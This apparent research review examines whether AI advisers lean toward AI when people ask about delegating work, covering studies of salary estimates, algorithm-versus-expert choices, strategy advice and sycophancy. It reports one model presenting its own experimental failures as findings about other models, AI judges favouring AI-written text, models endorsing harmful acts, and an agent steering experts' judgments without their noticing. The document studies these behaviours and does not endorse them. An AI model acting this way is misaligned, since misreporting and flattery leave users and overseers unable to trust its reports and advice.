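Detecting bias requires a correct answer for comparison. For salaries, Trabelsi and colleagues used US government records of employers' H-1B visa applications for skilled foreign workers. They matched jobs with AI-related titles to jobs with other titles in the same year, occupation, state, industry and wage level, producing a set of 2,004 jobs, half of them in AI. The matching matters because AI jobs may cluster in particular places and industries. If models overestimated every salary at Californian software firms, for example, that could look like a preference for AI in an unmatched comparison.

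The models estimated each salary from the job's title, occupation, location, industry, year and number of positions. On average they overestimated salaries by 11.0 per cent for AI jobs and 3.5 per cent for the matched jobs. All 11 models overestimated salaries by more for AI jobs, with differences of 4.6 to 18.9 percentage points.

Matched jobs can still differ in ways that the records do not show, so the researchers also swapped titles. They took 495 pairs, each with one AI job and one other job, and gave the models each job's details under both titles. A model might see the same post in the same city and industry once as a software developer and once as a machine learning engineer. The AI title raised estimated pay by 10.2 per cent on average, but the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7 per cent more in the records. Relative to the estimates under the other title, those under the AI title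 were therefore about 7 per cent higher than the records support (1.102 / 1.027 ≈ 1.07).

The swap changes the whole job title, so it can't show that the word "AI" was responsible. "Machine learning engineer" may also suggest a more specialised job. The researchers would have preferred titles that differed only in an AI label, but found too few.

Another doubt is that the models had to estimate salaries, but their estimates were compared with the prevailing wage, the standard rate for an occupation in an area at a given skill level. Employers can pay more than this rate, and if they exceed it by more for AI specialists, some of the apparent overestimate is correct. The matching makes this problem worse, because two jobs with the same occupation, state and wage level will tend to have similar standard rates whatever their titles. The 2.7 per cent may therefore understate how much more AI jobs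 pay. Comparing the estimates with the pay each employer offered would help settle this.

The third experiment avoids the problem because its benchmark is a simple count. The models estimated how many degrees or other credentials a US college programme had awarded in a given year. Half of the 608 yearly records came from AI programmes and half from neighbouring fields such as computer science, networking and cybersecurity. Trabelsi and colleagues chose close neighbours to rule out general enthusiasm for high technology as an explanation. They matched the records by year, award level, region, institution type and size, and approximate number of awards the year before. The models also received the previous year's number.

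In 209 records the true number was zero, which makes a percentage error impossible to calculate. The researchers therefore added one to both numbers and took the logarithm of their ratio:

error = log((1 + predicted) / (1 + actual))

The ratio is the predicted number of awards divided by the actual number, so a prediction of 12 for a programme that made 9 gives a ratio of 1.3. On average, the ratio was 28 per cent higher for AI programmes than for their neighbours (95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 46 per cent). It was 39 per cent higher when AI programmes were compared with computer science alone, though that comparison used only 84 records.

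A real bias seems likely, but its size is uncertain. Part of the gap probably reflects how new many AI programmes are. Among the 462 records with data for the previous year, the excess fell to 15 per cent and was only just statistically significant. It was significant in only one of the three years, 2024. Across models, it ranged from 7 per cent for a Qwen model to 92 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, and was significant for six of the 11.

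All 11 models leaned toward AI in both the salary and the degree experiments. Trabelsi and colleagues point out that the models are not independent, so their agreement does not count as 11 independent confirmations. This lack of independence is also a problem for users, because a manager who asks another company's assistant for a second opinion may get the same lean, whereas two human consultants might be biased in different directions.

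### Choosing between an expert and an algorithm

None of these tasks involved delegation. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) came closer in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, where models chose between a human expert and an algorithm. They adapted two well-known experiments on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to distrust algorithms even when the algorithms perform better.

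In one experiment, the models rated from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, ranging from estimating air traffic to recommending music. In the other, the models received ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, with the actual outcomes, and had to bet $100 on which of the two would get the next case right. One predictor had been right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, and the human was the more accurate one in half of the trials. A model that followed the evidence would therefore choose each of them equally often.

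The eight models that the researchers tested in mid-2024 all rated the human experts as more trustworthy, by an average of 5 to 31 points, but most favoured the algorithm when they had to bet. For example, they bet on the algorithm in 70 per cent of trials about students' performance. In a control experiment the researchers called both predictors algorithms, and the models as a group showed no consistent preference for either. This suggests that the labels "human" and "algorithm" caused the difference.

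Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments in January 2026 with larger and smaller versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4, and much of that pattern had disappeared. The regression they fitted to each year's bets implies the following chances that a model would bet on the better predictor in a typical task.

| | Human expert was better | Algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
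| Larger models, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller models, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger models, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The remaining advantage for algorithms in 2026 narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). However, a preference for algorithms is hard to detect when models are nearly always right, and they can now easily tell a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time from one that is right half the time. Such a preference would matter more if the expert and the algorithm had equal records, or if neither had a record, as often happens when an organisation considers a new system.

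Trust ratings moved in the opposite direction. In 2026, the average gap between ratings of the human and the algorithm was close to zero for five of the six models, while GPT-5 slightly favoured the algorithm. Yet every model rated the algorithm higher significantly more often than chance. Both results can be true if a model rates the algorithm a few points higher on most tasks and the human many points higher on a few. The models still rated human experts higher on subjective tasks. Larger models favoured algorithms more than smaller ones did, so this preference may grow as models improve.

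If advice follows the same pattern, a manager who shows the assistant the results of a trial will get a fairer comparison than one who asks in general terms whether to trust an AI system.

### When a model judges AI-made work

The results of a trial may depend on an AI judge. Suppose an insurer has an AI system draft replies to customers for a month and then asks its AI assistant whether those replies are better than the staff's. If the assistant is biased towards AI-written text, the comparison will favour delegation before anyone asks it for advice on delegating.

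The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard the group expects of its employees. Models can also judge their own work poorly. In an earlier round of the tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them so little room to respond that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities. Epoch noticed because it holds the models' work to the same standards as its employees' work, a check that the insurer in the example would not have.

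The evidence that models prefer AI-written text is more direct. Laurito, Kulveit and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models favour text written by language models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses that work by comparing which model wrote each text with which model chose it, and finds no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. Other research does find self-preference when models act as judges. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce the bias and could make it worse. The insurer's staff would be at a disadvantage whether the assistant favours its own writing or AI writing in general. Either preference is a bias only if the human version was at least as good as the AI version.

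### Training text and the assistant's identity

Models may lean toward AI because of the text they learn from. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that public discussion increasingly links AI with growth and innovation, so models learn to treat the term as a sign of promise. The trust ratings fit this idea fairly well. The 2024 models showed the most distrust of algorithms in roughly the same tasks as human survey respondents did, which would be expected if the models had absorbed people's attitudes. Bo and colleagues think the later shift may partly reflect more favourable views of AI in newer training text, but they could not separate this from improvements in the models' reasoning.

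The salary estimates were higher than the official records, but training text could still be the cause. Models learn about salaries from news stories, recruitment adverts and forum posts, which may exaggerate what AI jobs pay. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues more generally that models do not simply reproduce the patterns in their data. It points out that they typically exaggerate the biases they learn, and that their preference for model-written text is unlikely to come from training data at all.

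That preference may have a separate cause, unrelated to opinions about AI. Search systems that rank passages by meaning also favour model-written passages over human ones that make the same points. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes a hypothesis that these systems treat low perplexity as a sign of relevance. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and it tends to be low for model-written text. A judge influenced in this way could prefer an AI system's draft without favouring or opposing the use of that system to replace people.

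Comparing a model before and after the later stages of its training would show whether training text is responsible. Bladon and Bent (2026) did this for attitudes to countries in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They tested seven base models, which had only learned to predict text, and the chat model built from each, by having them choose between countries in matched scenarios. In six of the seven pairs, the later training shifted the model's choices in the direction associated with its developer's country or region, although many people had assumed that such biases came from the text. Researchers could make the same comparison with the salary question. If an AI title raised a base model's estimate as much as a chat model's, the text would be the likely cause.

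Developers usually tell chatbots that they are AI assistants, and Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that this may strengthen the lean towards AI. The evidence for this is weak. Their instructions for the recommendation lists did not mention that the model was an AI, although it may have learned this in earlier training. When Bo and colleagues replaced "an algorithm" with "an LLM agent" in the 2024 trust ratings, the models gave it lower ratings, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models favoured their own kind.

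Models' bias towards their own developers also seems small and inconsistent. *Value Leakage* (2026) had models estimate the probability that large language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035, and varied which AI company the question tagged. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3 per cent higher when the question tagged its own developer, Anthropic. GPT-5.5 showed no such difference for OpenAI, and Gemini's estimates were slightly lower for Google. Models might still favour AI in general, even if they don't favour their developers. A more direct test of this would tell one copy of a model that it is an AI assistant and another that it is a human adviser, then compare their answers.

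### Agreeing with a view the user never expressed

The lean towards AI could also be sycophancy. People who consult a chatbot have already chosen to use AI, so a model might infer that they like it and agree with that view even if they haven't expressed it.

Let g be the model's guess about a user's stance when the user hasn't stated one. The advice is b + k·g. When users state their stance, s, it replaces the guess, and the advice is b + k·s as before. The answer to a neutral question therefore measures the adviser's own lean, b, only if g is zero.

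Suppose two advisers have k = 0.5 and both give advice of +0.2 to a user who has expressed no preference. One has a lean of +0.2 and makes no guess about the user's stance. The other has no lean but assumes that the user's stance is +0.4.

| What the user says | Adviser with an own lean | Adviser that presumes enthusiasm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| "I'm keen on AI" (+0.4) | +0.4 | +0.2 |
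| "I have no view either way" (0) | +0.2 | 0 |
| "I'm sceptical about AI" (−0.4) | 0 | −0.2 |

If users declare themselves sceptics, the adviser that only presumed enthusiasm turns against AI, while the one with its own lean becomes neutral. The sceptic's answer alone isn't enough to tell the two kinds of adviser apart, because an adviser whose own lean is 0.2 and whose k is 1 would also give the sceptic −0.2. The stance-swap test separates them by averaging the answers to the sceptic and the enthusiast, which gives b. That average is +0.2 for an adviser with its own lean, however sycophantic it is, and zero for one that only presumes enthusiasm. If training text or the assistant's identity causes the default lean, the average should favour AI.

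A researcher could run this check on the salary experiment by adding one sentence to the prompt, such as "I think AI jobs are overhyped" or "I think AI jobs are the future". The effects of the two stances will cancel out only if the stances are equally strong and the model defers equally to both. A version in which the user says they have no view either way helps because it replaces the model's guess about the user's view without giving the model anything to agree with.

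Neither study varied the user's attitude in this way, but their results make it unlikely that the user's presumed enthusiasm for AI is the whole explanation. Overestimating how many students earned an AI degree at an unnamed college would not obviously please anyone. The explanation is more plausible for the recommendation lists, because an open question about the best skills to learn leaves room for an answer tailored to what the user might hope to hear.

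The raters who compare answers during training might also like AI. If so, training could reward favourable answers about AI whoever was asking, even a declared sceptic. Like sycophancy, this bias would come from people's preferences, but the model would behave as if it had its own preference for AI.

If models assume that users are enthusiastic about AI unless told otherwise, sycophancy would itself favour delegation when users don't state their views, because the model would be agreeing with the enthusiasm it had assumed. The objection that agreement has no direction of its own would then hold only for users who do state their views. Users could correct the assumption by stating their doubts or saying that they have no view. If the model instead had a bias towards AI that didn't depend on what it assumed about users, saying that they have no view would not help.

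### From recommending AI to recommending delegation

A model that recommends AI as a career or an investment will not necessarily advise a manager to delegate to it. Someone can buy shares in an AI company and still want nurses to handle triage, and advice to study machine learning assumes that people will keep doing that work. Even a model that ranks AI first on every list of careers or investments can advise a company to use AI to assist its staff rather than replace them.

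The inflated salary estimates could even discourage delegation. Suppose a company wants to build its own AI system and asks an assistant what ten engineers will cost. If they would earn $150,000 each and the assistant's estimate is 7 per cent too high, the project looks $105,000 a year more expensive than it is. Overestimating the number of graduates might have the opposite effect, by making AI specialists seem easier to hire.

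The bets are closer to real delegation, because the model decides who does a task. Bo and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who asks ChatGPT whether to replace employees with automated tools and is influenced by ChatGPT's opinion of algorithms. But the models they tested were placing their own bets, not advising anyone. The bet also concerned a single prediction, so only accuracy mattered. A manager also has to consider who will answer for mistakes, what happens to the staff, and whether the organisation could take the work back later. A model that judges accuracy perfectly could still give poor advice on these other questions.

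How prominently an assistant presents the option of using AI may matter more for delegation than the researchers' cautious label suggests. A council leader who asks how to shorten the queue for housing repairs may never have thought of having AI decide which repairs come first. If the assistant lists that option first, the leader can come to favour it, and a sycophantic assistant can then reinforce that preference.

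Suppose in the algebra that the leader starts at zero and gives each conversation a weight of 0.5, and that the model makes no guess about their stance. If the model has its own lean of 0.2 toward AI and no sycophancy, the leader's stance rises by 0.1 each time and reaches +0.5 after five conversations. If sycophancy (k) is 0.5, each answer also builds on the support that earlier ones created, and the stance reaches +0.82. With sycophancy but no lean, it stays at zero. The example leaves out the contrary information that made people more moderate in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, so the growth would probably be slower in practice. Still, a small lean toward AI could determine which way a sycophantic adviser pushes people who started with no preference.

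## Do models advise replacing workers or assisting them?

Models put AI at the top of many lists of recommendations, but when they have to choose whether a company should use it to assist workers or to replace them, they nearly always choose assistance.

In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked seven leading models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose between two business strategies in each of seven pairs. The pairs included automation or augmentation, short-term or long-term planning, and competing or collaborating with other firms. Across 15,000 simulations, the researchers varied the prompt and the kind of company, such as a start-up or a conglomerate. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, explains that if models based their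 advice on the details of each situation, their choices should vary.

In the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, the models consistently preferred assisting workers to replacing them, and rewording the prompt had little effect. Detailed descriptions of the company also made only a modest difference, according to a summary of the study.

### Pleasant words

Romasanta and colleagues think the models are repeating the tone of their training text. Business writing treats "augmentation", "collaboration" and "differentiation" (selling something distinctive) as progressive, while "commoditization" (competing on price with a standard product) sounds outdated. A model that has learned these associations will tend to recommend the strategy that sounds progressive, even to a company that would do better with the other one.

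The models' disagreement about whether a company should explore new possibilities or exploit its existing capabilities fits this account poorly. ChatGPT tended to favour exploration, while other models leaned more toward exploitation, even though "exploitation" sounds less pleasant. This may be because management writers use the word neutrally, but if a word's associations depend on context, they are harder to use as an explanation of the models' advice.

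Augmentation may also be good advice for most companies. The uniform answers are evidence that the advice depends too little on the particular company, but they don't show that augmentation was the wrong choice for it. A researcher could test whether the word "augmentation" causes the preference by describing both arrangements without naming them. For example, the researcher could ask a model whether software should settle insurance claims or claims staff should settle them with the software's help. If the models still preferred augmentation, they would seem to favour the arrangement itself rather than the word.

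### Whether the advice mirrors the manager

The study counts against the claim that AI advice merely mirrors the user. Its questions stated no preference, yet the models' answers still clustered around augmentation. This means the models lean towards augmentation themselves, unless their answers reflect an assumption that managers want to hear about it.

The small effect of rewording is much weaker evidence about sycophancy. The researchers varied the company and the form of the prompt, for example by asking an open question or requesting pros and cons. The University of Duisburg-Essen mentions no prompt in which the manager expressed a preference for automation or augmentation. The study therefore did not test sycophancy. Even a highly sycophantic model would have given steady answers, because the user's stance never changed.

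The earlier algebra shows what could happen if managers did state a preference. Let s now be the manager's stance on replacing workers rather than assisting them, and b the model's own lean on the same question. If b is −0.3 and k is 0.5, a manager who mildly favours replacement (s = +0.4) receives advice of −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.1, which is still against it. The advice favours replacement only when s is above 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If b is only −0.05, that threshold falls to 0.1, and the advice would encourage almost every manager who wanted to replace workers.

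The study can't show which case is closer to the truth, because a forced choice records which option a model prefers but not how strongly. A model with a slight preference for augmentation could choose it every time. The stance-swap test would help if models had to give a rating or write a full memo instead of making a single choice.

Real managers can also get around the models' lean. One recommendation that follows from the study is to ask the model for strong arguments for the less fashionable option. This is sensible for someone who wants a balanced view, but a manager who has already decided to dismiss staff can make the same request and use the answer to justify the decision to the board.

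Managers also don't usually make a model choose between two options. When the researchers didn't force a choice, the models often recommended both strategies. If they did the same when asked about AI, they might suggest automating routine work and assisting staff with the rest, which would involve more delegation than the forced choices imply.

### A preference for doing nothing

Models may also resist replacing workers because of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. Dismissing staff is an action with visible victims, so an adviser with this bias might oppose it even if keeping them would eventually do as much harm.

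*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Some set self-interest against the common good, and others set costs and benefits against moral rules. In the second kind, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the participants and usually endorsed inaction. A second study, with 490 participants, found the same, and also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", unlike people. The wording of a question could therefore change the results even when the action stayed the same.

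These were models from the generation of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including some newer ones, on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which is now in pain. In the first version, a friend will kill the deer if the driver says to, and the question is whether the driver should tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether the driver should stop them. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Answering no to both means not intervening in either version, although the deer is killed only in the second.

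| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% |

Some newer models still have omission bias, but it is far from universal. Three of the models in the table intervened in both versions more often than they did nothing in both. In each of the three families where the researchers compared two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias.

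The figures probably overstate how often the problem arises. Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas on which models playing five kinds of moral philosopher had disagreed. On average, five of the 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, chose inaction in both versions of 17 per cent of these dilemmas, but did so for only 6 per cent of a sample of those left out. In the main test, the researchers also had the models answer without reasoning first. When the other eight models reasoned step by step, their average rate of inaction in both versions fell from 30 to 14 per cent, though their rate of acting in both rose from 6 to 14 per cent. But asking them to argue against their first answer, as a careful manager might, raised the rate of inaction to 40 per cent.

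The test also can't separate a preference for inaction from a bias towards answering "no", because "no" always meant inaction. Cheung and colleagues had found both tendencies. Small changes in presentation can also greatly affect the results of such tests. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive even to changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

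None of this research concerned delegation. If omission bias does affect advice about it, the direction would depend on the default. A council leader would tend to hear "no" both when asking whether to introduce an AI system for housing repairs and when asking whether to switch off one that arrived in a software update. The bias would therefore discourage delegation while people still do most of the work, and favour it where AI has become the default.

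### Assistance can also hand over decisions

In the strategy study, models leaned towards advising companies to augment workers with AI rather than replace them. Both options used AI, so this preference does not show a lean against AI itself. Advice to augment can raise or lower total delegation, depending on what companies would have done without the advice.

In a rough illustration, a company's delegation score is 0 if it uses no AI, 0.4 if it uses AI to assist workers, and 1 if it uses AI to replace them. In this example, 100 companies all follow a model's advice to use AI to assist workers.

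| What the companies would have done | Average delegation before advice | Average delegation after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 70 use no AI, 20 assist, 10 replace | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 20 use no AI, 20 assist, 60 replace | 0.68 | 0.40 |

The advice more than doubles delegation in the first group, although no company replaces anyone. The score of 0.4 is arbitrary and may be too low if workers usually accept what the AI suggests.

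A randomised trial suggests that even experts often follow an AI's advice. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 analysts who specialise in working out causes and effects from data. Each analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and then recommended whether to roll out a policy or discontinue it. The analysis required four decisions, each with two defensible options. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) identifies the agent as Claude Code.

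The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The agent's lean also made them 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken. The agent's lean on the final recommendation, set by a separate coin flip, had a smaller effect of 17 points. This narrowly missed statistical significance, but the earlier choices had already strongly influenced the recommendation by then. The agent's leans on the analytical decisions alone predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

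Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. The trial also set the agent's leans artificially, so it shows how readily experts follow a lean, not how strongly agents lean in ordinary work. Still, the influence was the opposite of sycophancy, because most analysts adopted the agent's view while the agent did not adapt its advice to what they wanted.

This could make augmentation a larger handover to AI than partial automation. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applications, and its officers, working alone, would disagree with the software on about 200 of them. If the software decides half of all the applications and officers decide the rest without AI, the software's view prevails in about 100 of the disputed cases, provided these are evenly spread. Alternatively, the software could draft all 1,000 assessments for officers to check. In the trial, analysts chose an option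 86 per cent of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14 per cent when the agent favoured the other, so the agent's preference determined roughly 72 per cent of the decisions. If officers deferred at the same rate, the software's view would prevail in 144 of the 200 disputed cases. The bank would keep all its officers but hand over more of the decisions on which their judgment made a difference.

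Loan officers who check similar drafts every day might defer more or less than analysts working on an unfamiliar project. People also seem to keep control of the larger decisions when they use coding agents for everyday work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) finds that across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it.

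That division leaves people with less control than it might seem to. The four decisions in the trial were about how to carry out an analysis, but they largely determined what the analysts recommended. More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. A manager who read those justifications would have had little reason to suspect that the agent had determined the recommendation.

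Keeping workers matters even if they usually defer to the AI. They keep earning wages, which removes one route to gradual disempowerment, and some will catch errors that nobody would notice in a fully automated office. A bank that keeps its loan officers can also take lending decisions back from the software more easily than one that dismisses them, as long as the officers can still assess loans without it.

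## Does being agreed with make people rely on AI more?

Both views of sycophancy concern what the advice recommends, but the trust that agreement creates may matter more. Suppose the assistant agrees with the hospital director that AI triage is a bad idea. She finds its answer sensible, so she starts asking it about the night rota, a complaint against a surgeon and next year's budget, all of which she used to discuss with her deputy. The hospital has not bought a triage system, but an AI now influences more of its decisions.

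On this argument, an AI adviser could strengthen enthusiasm and reluctance about delegating to AI equally and still shift judgment from people to AI. This would happen only if agreement makes people, including those wary of AI, trust and consult an AI more, and if the AI replaces human judgment rather than adding to it.

### Endorsement and trust

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested whether endorsement raises trust. The paper shares several authors with the ELEPHANT study of quarrels told from both sides. The team first compared how often 11 models and human advisers explicitly endorsed what someone had done or planned to do. The models did so 49 per cent more often than people. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer's actions in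 51 per cent of cases. For statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the rate was 47 per cent.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table compares those who received endorsement with those who received criticism.

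| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also trusted the adviser more if it had endorsed them. In the first and third experiments, their ratings of trust were 6 to 8 per cent higher for its competence and 6 to 9 per cent higher for its integrity. They also rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13 per cent higher, but this is a difference on a rating scale and doesn't mean that they would return 13 per cent more often.

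The argument about reliance requires agreement to increase trust and willingness to return even among people who dislike AI. As far as we can tell from the data, it does, since none of the personal traits that Cheng and colleagues examined significantly changed these effects. In the first experiment, however, endorsement did more to strengthen people's belief that they were right if they viewed AI favourably. This is some support for the suspicion that agreeable advice influences enthusiasts more than sceptics.

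However, more trust does not necessarily mean more influence. In the second experiment, an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. Participants trusted the reply less when they believed it came from an AI, yet it changed their view of the quarrel just as much. A small rise in trust may therefore do little to people's decisions. But endorsement had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser more objective, and many participants described sycophantic models as "fair" or "honest".

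The experiments also had no neutral adviser for comparison, so the difference in trust could come partly from people rating an AI lower because it had just told them they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral version was hard to construct because participants often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include an impartial chatbot. GPT-4o wrote its replies and then removed any remaining validating language. For three weeks, 1,364 American adults discussed personal matters with an agreeable, impartial or challenging version of the chatbot, or had no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations, on subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user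 was considering something unwise, so that agreement could do harm.

After three weeks, participants with the agreeable chatbot still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. But their preference for people over the AI was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than that of participants with the impartial version. This is a small effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It appeared early and lasted throughout the study. People's prior trust in AI advice made no significant difference to it.

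Feeling understood by the chatbot and finding the conversations helpful each accounted statistically for much of the shift, but greater certainty did not. Participants also reported stronger intentions to act on the agreeable chatbot's advice. The role of feeling understood fits the third possibility well, because an assistant can make someone feel understood by agreeing with their doubts as easily as with their hopes.

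There is less evidence that the AI replaced other people. Participants with the agreeable chatbot spent as much time with others as those with the impartial one, but found those interactions slightly less satisfying. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with an agreeable chatbot made them feel more strongly that they had talked the problem through enough. A director who feels this way might skip the conversation with her deputy, but Ibrahim and colleagues asked about expectations and did not check whether participants later had fewer such conversations.

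Whether people want an agreeable adviser depends on the alternatives. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 54.6 per cent chose the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging version more often said it gave the most objective advice. A board choosing an adviser for a large purchase might care more about objectivity than someone deciding whether to end a friendship.

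Extra agreement does not always attract people, either. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with 30 decisions, it slightly reduced participants' wish to use the same chatbot again. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people's intention to use a chatbot was unrelated to how sycophantic they found it overall, or to how uncritically they thought it agreed. They were more inclined to use chatbots that seemed excited and less inclined to use obsequious-seeming ones.

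These results are compatible if, as the earlier experiments suggested, people want some agreement but little more than an ordinary chatbot gives them. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism, and Ibrahim and colleagues compared endorsement with deliberate impartiality, while Conlon and Schwardmann added agreement to a chatbot that already took the user's side. The subject may matter too, since people want comfort about a friendship more than about a savings plan.

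### When the AI agrees that machines are unsafe

None of these conversations were about whether to trust machines. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, came closer by having 224 Americans discuss autonomous vehicles, which take over driving from people. They chose the topic because opinion was fairly balanced. In a preliminary survey, 45 per cent of respondents were positive, 40 per cent negative and the rest neutral.

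Each participant talked to one of four chatbots. Two began with a balanced overview and then adopted the user's position, emphasising the benefits to supporters and discussing only the limitations and risks with sceptics. The other two kept presenting both sides. In each pair, one chatbot complimented the user and the other kept a neutral, professional tone. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale.

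| | Adopted the user's position | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |
| Complimentary tone | 3.55 | 4.03 |

Agreement seemed more genuine to participants when it came without flattery. One participant thought the neutral chatbot agreed with him because his points were good. Several whose chatbot also complimented them compared it to a "yes man" or called it insincere.

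Sun and Wang conclude that agreement in a neutral tone raises trust, whereas agreement with compliments lowers it. Their evidence is indirect because they estimated how agreement affected perceived authenticity and how authenticity related to trust, but did not report average trust for each of the four groups. Agreement also reduced irritation and the urge to find fault, and these reductions were associated with greater trust in the chatbot's competence and a stronger intention to keep using it. Both findings depend on correlations between ratings that participants gave in the same questionnaire. Someone who liked the chatbot for any reason might rate it as both authentic and trustworthy.

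Average attitudes to the vehicles did not differ significantly before and after the conversation, and most participants moved by a point or less. As with the donations, the average could stay stable even if people's existing attitudes strengthened. Sun and Wang also counted how many people's attitudes had stayed the same or strengthened. They found this in 68 to 73 per cent of people with the agreeing chatbots and 57 to 60 per cent with the balanced ones. They describe the analysis as exploratory and report no significance test for the difference.

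This pattern roughly matches the third possibility, which predicts more trust in the AI but little change of opinion on the topic discussed. But Sun and Wang combined sceptics and supporters of autonomous vehicles in their analysis of trust and in their figures for strengthened attitudes, so the supporters may account for the whole gain in trust. If opinion in the experiment resembled that in the preliminary survey, each experimental group contained only about 22 sceptics, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

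A chatbot that warns sceptics about unreliable machines could gain or lose their trust. The warning may make it seem honest, much as pointing out rust makes a car dealer seem honest, or it may remind them that the chatbot is an unreliable machine too. Sun and Wang recorded everyone's attitude to the vehicles before the conversation, so they could take a first look at this question using data they already had.

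### Handing over judgments in real conversations

Experiments put people in situations they might not have chosen. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined what people did of their own accord, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. An AI classifier rated the conversations, and the researchers worked from those ratings and from summaries that concealed users' identities.

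The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts seldom show what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of disempowerment.

| Potential for | What a severe case looks like |
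|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral questions to the AI |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 per cent of those about health, but less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of use. Managers who use AI mainly for technical work are therefore much less likely to have such conversations than people who ask about their marriage.

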